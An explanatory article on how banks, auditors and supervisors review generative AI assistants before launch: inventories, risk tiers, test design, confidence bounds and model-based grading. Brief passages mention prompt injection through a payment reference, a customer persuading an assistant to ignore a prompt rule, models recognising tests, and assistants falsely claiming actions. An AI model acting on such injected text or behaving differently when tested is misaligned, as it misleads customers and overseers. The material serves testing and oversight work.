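# Assurance and readiness reviews of generative AI deployments by supervisors and auditors

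## Reviews of generative AI systems: who carries them out and what assurance means

In a readiness review, a reviewer judges against stated criteria whether an organisation should launch a generative AI system, expand its use or keep it running. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Reviewers may be employees of the organisation or outsiders acting under a contract or legal power. They aim to provide assurance, which is a reader's justified confidence in a stated claim, based on an independent reviewer's evidence. Many of the published methods come from banking, where regulators were already examining banks' statistical models before generative AI arrived.

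A bank's customer-service assistant illustrates what there is to check. The Singapore bank DBS (2026) announced in July that its two assistants, DBS Joy for companies and digibot for individuals, were bringing generative AI to more than 10 million users in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It expected them to handle over a million chats a month. Joy used to tell corporate customers where in the online bank to look for a payment. Now it looks up the transaction itself and answers the question "Did my payment to ABC company go through?" DBS planned to let digibot request fee waivers and block or replace cards by the end of the year. The assistants may take such actions only when a logged-in customer instructs them to. Customers can still turn to a member of staff.

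### The model and the system around it

Such an assistant composes its sentences with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model alone has no access to a customer's account and cannot block a card. The bank has to add instructions (the prompt), a connection to account records, documents on fees and products, filters on inputs and outputs, and links to the software that carries out transactions. It also needs staff to take over difficult chats. A generative AI system is all of this together, in one particular use. The bank does not have to own the model. For example, the British assistant described in Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) runs on Google's Gemini.

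EU law makes the same distinction between models and systems. A recital of the AI Act, in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own", since they need further parts such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act and similar frameworks aim to give model providers and system providers separate obligations, but that older definitions of both terms fit today's language models badly.

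The system matters more to a reviewer than the model, because the system determines how a fault affects people. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes the same fault in three settings. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot with the same fault may invent a refund policy. An assistant that can take actions may pay out the wrong refund, or tell the customer it has done something it hasn't. A model's high score on a public leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a system built on it is fit to launch.

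Checking each component separately is also not enough. According to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a small error in one component can grow as the next one processes it, and two components may interpret the same content differently. Information can also lose its meaning as it passes through several components, even when each works as it should. The guidance is about AI tools that accounting firms use in their audits, but these points also apply to a bank's assistant. For example, one step might fetch a fee table with its exceptions in a footnote, a second might summarise the table, and a third might turn the summary into an unconditional promise to the customer.

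AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* observes that much current testing work looks at the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose models that suppliers offer, and much less looks at whole applications. The pilot it describes tried to narrow this gap by matching 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

### Why these systems are hard to check

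A validator can check a credit-scoring model by comparing the defaults it predicted with those that happened, and conventional software usually has a specification that fixes the right output for a given input. Neither check works for an assistant like digibot, because customers ask in whatever words they like, and two correct answers may share almost no wording while a wrong answer may differ from a right one by a single digit. Earlier bank chatbots were easier to test. A Fitch Ratings analyst quoted in *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* (Chee, 2026) describes them as designed around repetitive queries and a narrow set of rules, and a patient tester could work through those. Besides fabrication, the FRC lists omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies as ways a free-text answer can fail. Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to know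 what the answer should have contained.

The same question can also get different answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, separate two causes. The first is deliberate. At each step the model gives every candidate token (a word or a piece of one) a score $z_i$, and the software then draws one token at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

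where $T$, the "temperature", is a setting. A high temperature spreads the draw over many tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the highest-scoring token wins every time, so in principle a temperature of zero removes the variation. The second cause survives that setting: the scores themselves fluctuate between identical requests, because the supplier processes each request in a batch with other people's and may send successive requests to different chips.

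It is less clear how much this matters. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, gave a different output about a quarter of the time, and Meta's llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Both models are old, and the measure counts any change of wording, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would change the substance of its advice. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, got fully consistent output from models about the size of llama3.1-8b, and argues that audit requirements in finance put reproducibility ahead of capability. That seems too strong, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Variation still matters, since one correct answer in a test does not show that the next customer will get it too, but a reviewer can cope with some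 variation by repeating tests and keeping the transcripts.

When a team builds on an ordinary software library, it picks a version, tests it and decides when to move to the next. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a team lacks this control over a language model on the supplier's own servers, since the model's behaviour can change while its version and address stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while the model behind the name went through several versions. They looked at nine suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found none that published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the supplier's safety documents. They used only public material, and a large bank may learn more under its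 contract. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 hosted model services every hour for over four months and found more than 35 points at which something had probably changed. Their method detects new hardware as readily as a new model, so some of those changes may have made no difference that a customer would notice.

Finally, the assistant can take actions. Starling's assistant, for example, can already set up automatic transfers into a customer's savings. Staff can correct a wrong answer about a fee if someone spots it, but by the time anyone checks a transfer, the money has moved. A review of such a system has to cover what the assistant is allowed to do and who must approve its actions, and compare the actions in the logs with what the assistant told the customer.

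### The reviewers and their powers

The first people to check an assistant are the team that owns it. They know it best, and they also want it to launch. Larger banks therefore have independent validators, staff who neither built the system nor own it and whose job is to test and challenge it. Internal audit stands further back and asks whether the bank's governance and controls work, including the validators' own work. (A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as human approval or an output filter.) Outside auditors and assurance firms come in under contract. Public audit offices, such as the UK's National Audit Office, examine government bodies, so they would look at a benefits agency's chatbot and not at a private bank's. A supervisor is a public authority that oversees firms and can examine them. The details vary by country and by firm, but the usual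 pattern is this:

| Reviewer | Reports to | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Owning team | The head of the business that runs the service | Changes to the system; from the model's supplier, only what the contract provides |
| Independent validators | The chief risk officer or an equivalent | Documents and test access inside the firm; often a delay to launch, where the firm's policy gives them a veto |
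| Internal audit | The board, usually through its audit committee | Access to records and staff under a charter from the board; it can escalate a problem but does not run the fix |
| Outside auditor or assurance firm | The client, and any other reader the contract names | Whatever access the contract grants; it can refuse to give a favourable conclusion |
| Public audit office | The legislature | Records of public bodies, by law; its recommendations seldom bind |
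| Supervisor | Its own leadership, under the law that created it | Records and explanations from the firm, by law; corrective action, with penalties behind it |

Internal reviewers are close to the system, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits of AI as credible or independent, partly because organisations do them in different ways and rarely share the results. External audits address that concern, but if one starts only after launch, harm may spread before it leads to a remedy. An outside firm also depends on its client for access and usually for its fee. None of the bank's own reviewers can compel the model's supplier to do more than the contract requires, but supervisors sometimes can, where the law gives them authority over a bank's suppliers.

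The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November. It introduces a framework for examiners who look at banks' use of "super intelligence". The technology industry normally uses that term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the OCC uses it for ordinary AI, including AI used in customer service. A footnote in the framework equates the term with the technologies that US law has until now called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The wording follows a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to drop the older term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that several agencies still use both. In the discussion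 of OCC documents below, "AI" stands for the OCC's "super intelligence". The framework guides examiners and, as the law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), sets no new expectations for banks.

### The parts of an assurance claim

Writers on AI often use "assurance" loosely. *Mind the Gap*, a Stanford paper on AI assurance, applies the word to a collection of techniques, from assessments to certification, for measuring the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of AI products and organisations. Auditors use the word more narrowly. Under their professional standards, an assurance engagement involves a subject, a party responsible for it, a reviewer independent of that party, a reader who will rely on the result, criteria for judging the subject, and evidence.

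For a bank's assistant, the responsible party is the bank, and the reader might be its board. The subject is the assistant with a particular model, prompt and set of permissions on a particular date. One criterion might be that the assistant never quotes a fee that differs from the published tariff. The bank has to choose its own criteria because no pass mark suits every application. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, contrasts the accuracy people need from a medical diagnosis tool with what they need from a general enquiry service. The evidence would include test transcripts, logs and records of the settings.

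Checking a published figure against the parts of an assurance engagement quickly shows how much the figure supports. DBS stated that in the first half of 2026 digibot resolved nine in ten queries without the customer needing a follow-up call. The statement has a responsible party and a subject, but it names no independent reviewer. Its criterion is the absence of a follow-up call, and a customer who believed a wrong answer would not have called either. The figure may well be a fair measure of the bank's call-centre load, but a claim that the answers were correct would need a different criterion and other evidence.

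Assurance also has two levels, reasonable and limited. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the reviewer expresses it as a positive opinion, for example that the controls worked as the bank described them. Limited assurance rests on less work, and the reviewer usually writes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest otherwise.

Tests, audits, certifications and supervisory examinations produce different things, though people often confuse them. A test puts inputs into a system and records the outputs, which provides evidence but not, on its own, an opinion. An audit, as Verma and colleagues define it, is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards or rules. It may draw on tests, documents and interviews. In certification, a certifying body issues a certificate attesting that a product, a person or an organisation's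 way of managing its work meets a standard. The EU's AI Act has a similar process called conformity assessment. For some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, a "notified body" carries it out, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state. The scope of a certificate matters because a firm may hold one for its management of AI in general without anyone having tested the assistant its customers talk to. In a supervisory examination, a public authority uses its legal powers to form its own view of a firm, such as a bank. The bank cannot decline the examination, and the authority writes the report for itself and the bank's management. In the United States the report is confidential, so a customer can't use it to find out whether the assistant passed.

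## Choosing what to review and how deeply

A large bank uses AI in far more places than its validators could examine in depth. Before testing begins, the bank has to find out what AI it uses, record what each system may do, and judge how much harm each could cause. Reviewers use that judgement to decide how much work to put into each system. Mistakes at this stage are serious because reviewers won't find the faults in a system they don't test.

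### Finding the uses

The search produces an inventory with one entry for each use of AI. Each entry has to describe a use rather than a model, because the same model can need very different reviews in different settings. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial firms, took this approach in draft guidelines of November 2025. Under these guidelines, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a firm should list its uses of AI, assess the risk of each, and make clear who is responsible for both jobs. The national association of American insurance regulators, the NAIC, has drawn up optional exhibits that help an examiner establish how far an insurer uses AI.

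The OCC's framework, in Morrison Foerster's summary, suggests that the inventory link each system to its owner, its provenance (where the model and data came from), its degree of autonomy, its monitoring, and the arrangements for continuing if it fails. Ownership is the easiest of these to check. An opinion piece in American Banker, *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first, and specifies "not the committee, not the function, the human". An agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text.

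Banks often compile the list by asking heads of department, who may not know, for example, that an analyst pastes loan files into a free chatbot. AI features inside purchased software are even easier to miss. If a supplier adds a "summarise" button to a customer-records package in a routine update, nobody at the bank has bought an AI product, so nobody fills in the form. The bank's own definitions can also leave systems out. The OCC notes that its model risk principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so a bank that reuses its old model inventory may have no entry for a chatbot.

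A reviewer can compare the list with purchase orders, expense claims, suppliers' release notes and network traffic to AI services. Two separate searches even allow a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish. If one search finds $n_1$ uses, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ uses turn up in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a survey of departments finds 120 uses and a search of network logs finds 80, with 60 in common. Together they have found 140 different uses. The formula estimates a total of 160, so about 20 are still missing. It assumes that a use found in one search is no more or less likely to be found in the other. In practice, both searches will tend to miss tools that staff are hiding, so the true number is probably higher.

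### Writing down what each system may do

Once a use is on the list, its owner needs to write a purpose and permission statement. Morrison Foerster's summary gives the items a bank may record before deployment and again after a material change. The right-hand column below fills them in for an imaginary card-servicing assistant.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What it is for | Answering questions about cards and fees; blocking lost cards; refunding small fees |
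| What it is not for | Credit decisions, investment advice, complaints |
| Who or what may invoke it | Logged-in customers; no other software agent |
| Data and systems it may reach | The customer's own card and fee records; the published tariff |
| Actions it may take | Block a card; refund one fee a year, up to $30 |
| When a person must step in | Staff approve any larger refund; the owner suspends refunds if the day's total passes $5,000 |

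The reviewer can check each line, and the most useful check is often to compare the written permissions with the ones the system actually has. For example, the account the assistant uses to log in to the bank's systems may also allow it to change a customer's address, with only a sentence in the prompt forbidding this. That sentence is a much weaker safeguard than removing the permission from the account, because a customer might persuade the assistant to ignore it. In its discussion of cybersecurity, the OCC similarly says that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could get in.

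The line on what the system is *not* for matters because uses tend to grow. For example, staff may have a tool that drafts internal notes on customer complaints, and after a few months some of them start pasting the drafts into replies to customers. The software hasn't changed, so the bank's procedure for approving software changes doesn't start, and the drafts reach customers without the checks that a customer-facing tool would need. A reviewer can look for this by asking where the outputs go and whether the number or type of users has changed. These questions help only if the statement is specific, because a purpose such as "supporting customer operations" would cover almost any new use.

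### Assigning a risk tier

A risk tier is the class a bank assigns to a use based on the harm its failure could cause. Under the OCC's guiding principle, the tier may depend on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

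Suppose the agent pays any supplier's invoice that matches an order and is below $50,000. It handles 400 invoices a night, averaging $5,000 each. If a faulty update to the supplier records moved every account number down one row, the agent would send $2 million to the wrong accounts before staff arrived in the morning. The drafting model is one of the most capable on the market, but it can only write text for a colleague to edit. Morrison Foerster lists the factors that a bank could consider. The table shows illustrative scores for both systems on each factor, from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high).

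| Factor | Rules-based payment agent | Advanced drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Money goes to the wrong account (3) | A colleague gets a poor draft (1) |
| Reversibility | The bank has to ask each recipient for the money back (3) | The colleague deletes the draft (1) |
| Customer and financial impact | Up to $2 million a night (3) | Some wasted staff time (1) |
| Autonomy | Pays without approval (3) | A person edits every draft (1) |
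| Data sensitivity | Suppliers' bank details (2) | Internal documents (2) |
| Explainability | Anyone can read the rules (1) | Nobody can fully trace why it wrote a sentence (3) |
| Provenance | The bank's own staff wrote it (1) | An outside supplier trained it on undisclosed data (3) |
| Scope of permissions | Can start payments (3) | Can only return text (1) |
| Interdependencies | Relies on the supplier records and the payment system (2) | Relies on the document store and the supplier's servers (2) |

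The agent averages 2.3 and the drafting model 1.7. Both round to 2, so a bank that averages its factors would put them in the same middle tier. Averaging wrongly lets the agent's readable rules offset its power to send money away. A rule closer to the OCC's principle would start from the worst thing the system's permissions allow, and lower the tier only where a person has a real chance to stop it. That rule would put the agent in the top tier and the drafting model in the bottom one, as long as the drafting model stays an internal tool. If its drafts became the bank's reasons for refusing loans, its tier would have to rise.

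Human oversight is the most awkward factor. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Either may justify a lower tier, but a lower tier means less testing, including of whether the oversight works. If the bank gives a clerk one hour each morning to approve the agent's 400 payments, the clerk has nine seconds for each, which is hardly enough to compare an account number with the order. It seems safer to set the tier as if there were no oversight, and to lower it only after tests show that the person catches planted errors.

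The draft guidelines from Singapore's MAS assess risk materiality by impact, complexity and reliance. Impact covers the consequences of a failure for the firm, its customers and others. Reliance covers the system's autonomy and the human oversight of it. Impact and reliance together overlap heavily with the OCC's principle, but complexity, which depends on the technology, its application and its data, gives some weight to the technical sophistication that the OCC plays down. A firm that gave complexity a third of the weight would rank the drafting model higher and the payment agent lower.

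Both approaches have merit, because consequences determine how confident the bank needs to be and complexity affects how much work it takes to become that confident. The payment agent needs a thorough review, but a tester may finish it fairly quickly because the rules are short and always give the same result for the same input. Reaching the same confidence in the drafting model would take far more tests, and the bank doesn't need to be that confident in it. Complexity therefore helps the bank choose tests, but it is a poor basis for setting the tier.

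State supervisors in the United States also use tiers. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the supervisors' umbrella group published risk tiers in September, along with the questions and documents that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. The group's announcement, which Targeted News Service reproduced, extends the resource to state-licensed nonbank financial companies, so the tiers have to suit very different kinds of business.

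Under any tiering scheme, owners have a reason to under-rate the risk of their own systems, since a higher tier means a longer wait before launch. They may also do so in good faith, because people who have watched a system work well for months find it hard to imagine it failing. Independent validators should confirm the tier, at least for any system that can take actions or that deals with customers. For the rest, they can re-rate a random sample of those that owners rated low. If 5 out of 50 belong in a higher tier, a bank with 400 such systems probably has around 40 rated too low and should re-rate all 400.

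### From the tier to the review

The OCC's framework includes its own illustrative tier definitions. The scheme below is a separate example, invented to show how a bank might turn the factors into a work plan.

| Tier | What puts a use here | Work before launch | Who does it | Next full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A mistake wastes staff time, and the system can't act | A short checklist | The owner; validators check a sample | When the purpose, data or permissions change |
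| Medium | A mistake could mislead a customer or a decision-maker, but the bank can put it right | Tests on ordinary and difficult cases; a check of permissions | Validators, partly using the owner's tests | Every year, and after a material change |
| High | The system can move money, deny a service or expose sensitive data, and the harm is hard to undo | Tests of the whole system, including attempts to misuse it and a rehearsal of shutting it down | Validators, using their own tests | Every six months, and after a material change |

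The OCC suggests that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation, tighter limits on autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight and better preparation for failures. Limiting autonomy can be the cheapest option. If the bank capped the agent's payments at $20,000 a night and had staff approve the rest, it would cut the possible loss by 99% and might reasonably move the agent down a tier.

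The timetable should depend on more than the tier. Morrison Foerster notes that the scope, frequency and independence of the work may also reflect how fast the system changes, how much its outputs vary, and how far it relies on models that a supplier keeps updating. The rules-based agent may stay the same for years, whereas a chatbot in the medium tier might run on a model that its supplier replaces every few months. The chatbot could then need more frequent, though smaller, reviews than the agent.

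### How light the lightest review should be

In a speech on 7 July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). The time this would save reviewers supports her argument. If a full review takes 200 hours, a bank with 300 low-tier uses would need 60,000 hours to review them all, more than thirty years of one person's work. A two-hour checklist for each would take 600 hours in total. Heavy review can also make the bank's inventory of AI uses less complete, because staff who have to wait four months for permission to use a meeting summariser will be tempted to use one without telling anybody. Singapore's draft similarly allows that basic policies may be enough where AI is not an integrated part of a firm's business process.

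The main objection is that many small risks can add up. Suppose a bank has 200 low-tier uses, each with a 1% chance of causing a minor incident in a given year. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

and the bank should expect about two a year, which it can probably live with. But the uses may not be independent. If all 200 run on the same supplier's model, and the likeliest cause of trouble is a bad update to that model, the bank still averages two incidents a year, but they come as a 1% chance of 200 at once. No owner filling in a checklist for one tool would notice this. Data can build up in the same way, when thirty tools each see a harmless slice of a customer's records and one supplier receives them all.

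The OCC's framework only partly meets this objection. It includes interdependencies as a tiering factor and, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, suggests that internal reports may cover concentrations. But it also states that it does not imply any requirement to add up AI risk across the bank. A bank could therefore follow the framework closely without working out how many of its low-tier tools would fail together.

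A wider dispute over American bank supervision affects how much pressure examiners can apply here. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation introduced standards in August that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. Examiners may therefore find it harder to object to an incomplete inventory, which looks like a documentation problem until one of the missing systems causes a loss. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap such limits because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

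Lighter review of low-tier uses is defensible if the bank keeps them on its inventory and separately reviews whatever they share. One thorough review of the shared model, the filters and the supplier's access to data would cover the main way 200 small tools could fail together, and would take far less time than 200 full reviews.

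## Testing outputs and calculating what the results support

The risk tier determines how confident a bank needs to be in a system. To reach that confidence, validators ask the system questions, judge its answers, and calculate which failure rates are consistent with the results. The imaginary card-servicing assistant from the earlier example receives 200,000 customer questions a month.

### Building the test

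The validators start by defining failure precisely enough that two graders would apply the definition the same way. It might cover any fee that differs from the published tariff, any missing exception that would have changed what the customer pays, and any claimed action that isn't in the logs. They need to count needless refusals separately, because an assistant that declines every question never quotes a wrong fee. IMDA's testing guide also includes a check for over-caution in its tests for data leaks and undesirable content.

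The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests, and to measure each part of it separately. The guidance covers automated tests of models, but most of it also applies to tests of whole systems. Fixing the definition early also makes it harder for a team that is keen to launch to see the assistant round a $2.95 fee to "about $3" and then decide that this shouldn't count as an error.

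The validators also have to decide whether to judge single answers or whole conversations. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one of their test conversations, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. The final reply may look fine on its own, so a grader has to compare it with the cart and the earlier messages to see the danger.

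To estimate how often the assistant fails, the validators need questions like the ones customers will ask, in the same proportions. Before launch, the best source is usually a random draw from call-centre records or an older chatbot's logs, with names and account numbers replaced. The match won't be perfect, because people who typed "card fee" into the old chatbot may write a whole paragraph to a more capable one. Only a sample of live conversations can correct for that after launch.

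Random draws also miss rare questions. If one question in 200 concerns the account of a customer who has died, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. The validators can draw extra cases of this kind as long as they weight the results afterwards. If group $h$ makes up a share $w_h$ of real questions and the assistant fails on a proportion $p_h$ of them, the overall failure rate is

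$$p = \sum_h w_h\,p_h$$

Suppose the assistant fails on 0.5% of ordinary questions and on 10% of difficult ones, which make up 2% of the total. The overall failure rate is then 0.69%. On a test set split equally between the two groups, the unweighted rate would be 5.25%, which greatly overstates how many customers get a bad answer.

Hostile test cases belong in a separate set. In red teaming, testers attack the system as a fraudster or a mischievous customer might, for example by hiding an instruction in a payment reference that the assistant will read. IMDA's guide pairs red teaming with benchmarking, which measures a system against a fixed set of questions. According to Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that covers both methods.

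A successful attack proves that the system can fail in that way, but it doesn't show how often customers will encounter the failure, because the testers chose attacks that were likely to work. If 5 of 50 attacks succeed, it doesn't follow that the system will fail 10% of the time in ordinary use. A more skilful attacker might still get through even if every attack in the test fails.

If the team that owns the assistant repeatedly fixes whatever the tests uncover, the assistant may get better at those questions but no others. The International Network calls tuning a system on the same data that produces the final results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests splitting the cases into three sets that don't overlap: two to five cases for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until tuning is over. In a readiness review,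 the independent validators should keep the last set to themselves and make sure it is large enough to support their conclusions.

A small trial run will catch broken connections and grading mistakes before the full run. In the full run, the validators put each question to the assistant more than once because its answers vary. They record every input and output, the model version, supplier, prompt, temperature, filter settings and the version of any model that graded the answers. For a bank's assistant, they also record the tariff and permissions in force, and the time of each run in case the supplier changes the model without changing its name. They need these details to repeat a failed case under the same conditions and check whether a fix worked.

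The logs also help to explain failures. If the assistant quotes last year's fee, the log may show whether the search step fetched an old tariff or the model misread the current one. IMDA distinguishes output testing, which treats the application as a black box, from component testing, which examines its parts.

### From a clean run to a failure rate

Suppose the validators draw 300 questions at random and the assistant answers all of them correctly. Reporting a failure rate of zero would be a mistake, because a system that fails occasionally will often get through 300 questions without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

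$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 cases the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or about 1%, which allows up to about 2,000 bad answers a month. If the rate were 1% or higher, the test would have had at most about a 1 in 20 chance of finding no bad answers. The actual monthly number may differ from 2,000 and could be zero. For $n$ cases, the bound is approximately $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

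The validators need many more cases to establish a lower rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, or 200 bad answers a month, they need about 3,000 cases with no failures. If one case fails, they need about 4,700 in all to support the same claim. The table gives the bound for several possible results.

| Independent random cases | Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Bad answers a month at that rate |
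|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 3,100 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 520 |

Three failures in 3,000 cases are stronger evidence of a low failure rate than no failures in 300. A launch rule that requires only "no failures" therefore gives teams a reason to run small tests.

An assistant that fails on 0.5% of questions, or 1,000 out of 200,000 a month, has a 22% chance of getting through 300 random cases without a failure. If its owners may draw a new sample after each failed attempt, the chance of at least one clean run in three attempts is 53%. This gives them a reason to try again, so the validators need to count every run, including any later described as a rehearsal.

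Reviewers need to calculate the bound separately for each kind of failure, because a bank might tolerate clumsy explanations in 1% of answers but not answers that show customers each other's transactions at that rate. Sampling becomes impractical for the worst failures. Showing that a leak happens less than once in a million answers would take about three million test answers without a leak. The bank would do better to restrict the assistant's database account to the logged-in customer's records and then test that restriction directly.

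All these figures depend on the assumptions that the test questions are a random sample of what customers will ask, that the system does not change between the test and the launch, and that it behaves the same way during testing and after launch. Some models can recognise a test, which makes the third assumption less certain. The figures also depend on the cases being independent and the grader noticing every failure. These last two assumptions are often wrong in ways that the validators can calculate.

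### Cases that resemble one another

Test writers often save time with templates. They write "What does it cost to use my card in Japan?" and then swap in nine other countries. Thirty templates with 10 variants each make 300 cases, but an assistant that gets Japan right will probably get Norway right too, so the second question adds less information than an unrelated one would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

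$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a template. If $\rho$ is 0, a variant is as informative as an unrelated question. If $\rho$ is 1, all the variants of a template succeed or fail together.

With 10 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the 300 cases provide about as much information as $300/3.7 \approx 81$ independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 3.7% by the rule of three, or 3.6% by the exact formula. The 300 correct answers are therefore compatible with more than 7,000 bad answers a month, compared with the limit of 2,000 calculated by treating the cases as independent.

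The validators can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to show whether failures cluster. They have to take it from earlier tests that did produce failures, or assume a cautious value. In the worst case, a correlation of 1, they have only 30 independent cases and a bound of 9.5%. Writing more templates lowers the bound substantially without adding answers to grade. With 100 templates and three variants of each, the design effect at a correlation of 0.3 falls to 1.6 and the bound falls to about 1.6%.

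Running one question ten times shows how consistent the answer is but gives little evidence about other questions. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, presents a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation across repeated runs of the same question. It also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Margins of error are wider for the larger population because the evaluator may have happened to pick easy questions. A bank deciding whether to launch cares about the larger population because its customers will ask questions that weren't in the test.

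Averages can hide the difference between variation on the same question and variation across questions. The models NIST examined scored roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each question about tables than on each question about logic, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

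A bank would need different repairs for an assistant that always fails on the same questions and one that fails at random. Suppose two assistants each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try. One always fails on the same 3%, perhaps because a document is missing, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any question. If the validators ask every question four times, the first assistant gets all four tries right on 97% of questions and the second on only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$. Adding the missing document may fix the first assistant, while the second might need a check on every answer.

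*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models. It has 544 prompts, grouped in families of four closely related tasks, that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related prompts. All five scored 100% on a more lenient measure that allows several tries, so they could solve the tasks but didn't always do so. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

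These percentages don't predict how often a bank's assistant will fail. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. It also tests models on single questions, without the documents and tools that a bank would add. Even so, the drop from about 97% to 86% is a good reason to repeat and reword questions, because a validator who asks each question only once can't detect such a drop.

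### Grading answers with another model

If a person needs five minutes to check an answer against the tariff and the logs, 3,000 answers take 250 hours. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model to grade the answers. This model passes some bad answers and flags some good ones. The validators can measure how often it makes each error by having people grade a sample of the same answers, called the calibration set.

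Let $p$ be the true failure rate and $q$ the share of answers that the grader flags as failures. The grader's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of bad answers that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of good answers that it passes. The flags consist of real failures that the grader caught and good answers that it wrongly flagged, so

$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

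$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. Suppose the grader flags 4% of the card assistant's answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected failure rate is $0.02/0.78$, or about 2.6%. In every thousand answers, the grader flags 40, about 20 of them wrongly, and misses about 5 real failures. The bank should expect around 5,100 bad answers a month, rather than the 8,000 implied by the raw 4% rate.

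This grader's false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true failure rate of about 9%. Below that rate the raw figure is too high, and above it the raw figure is too low because missed failures outnumber false alarms.

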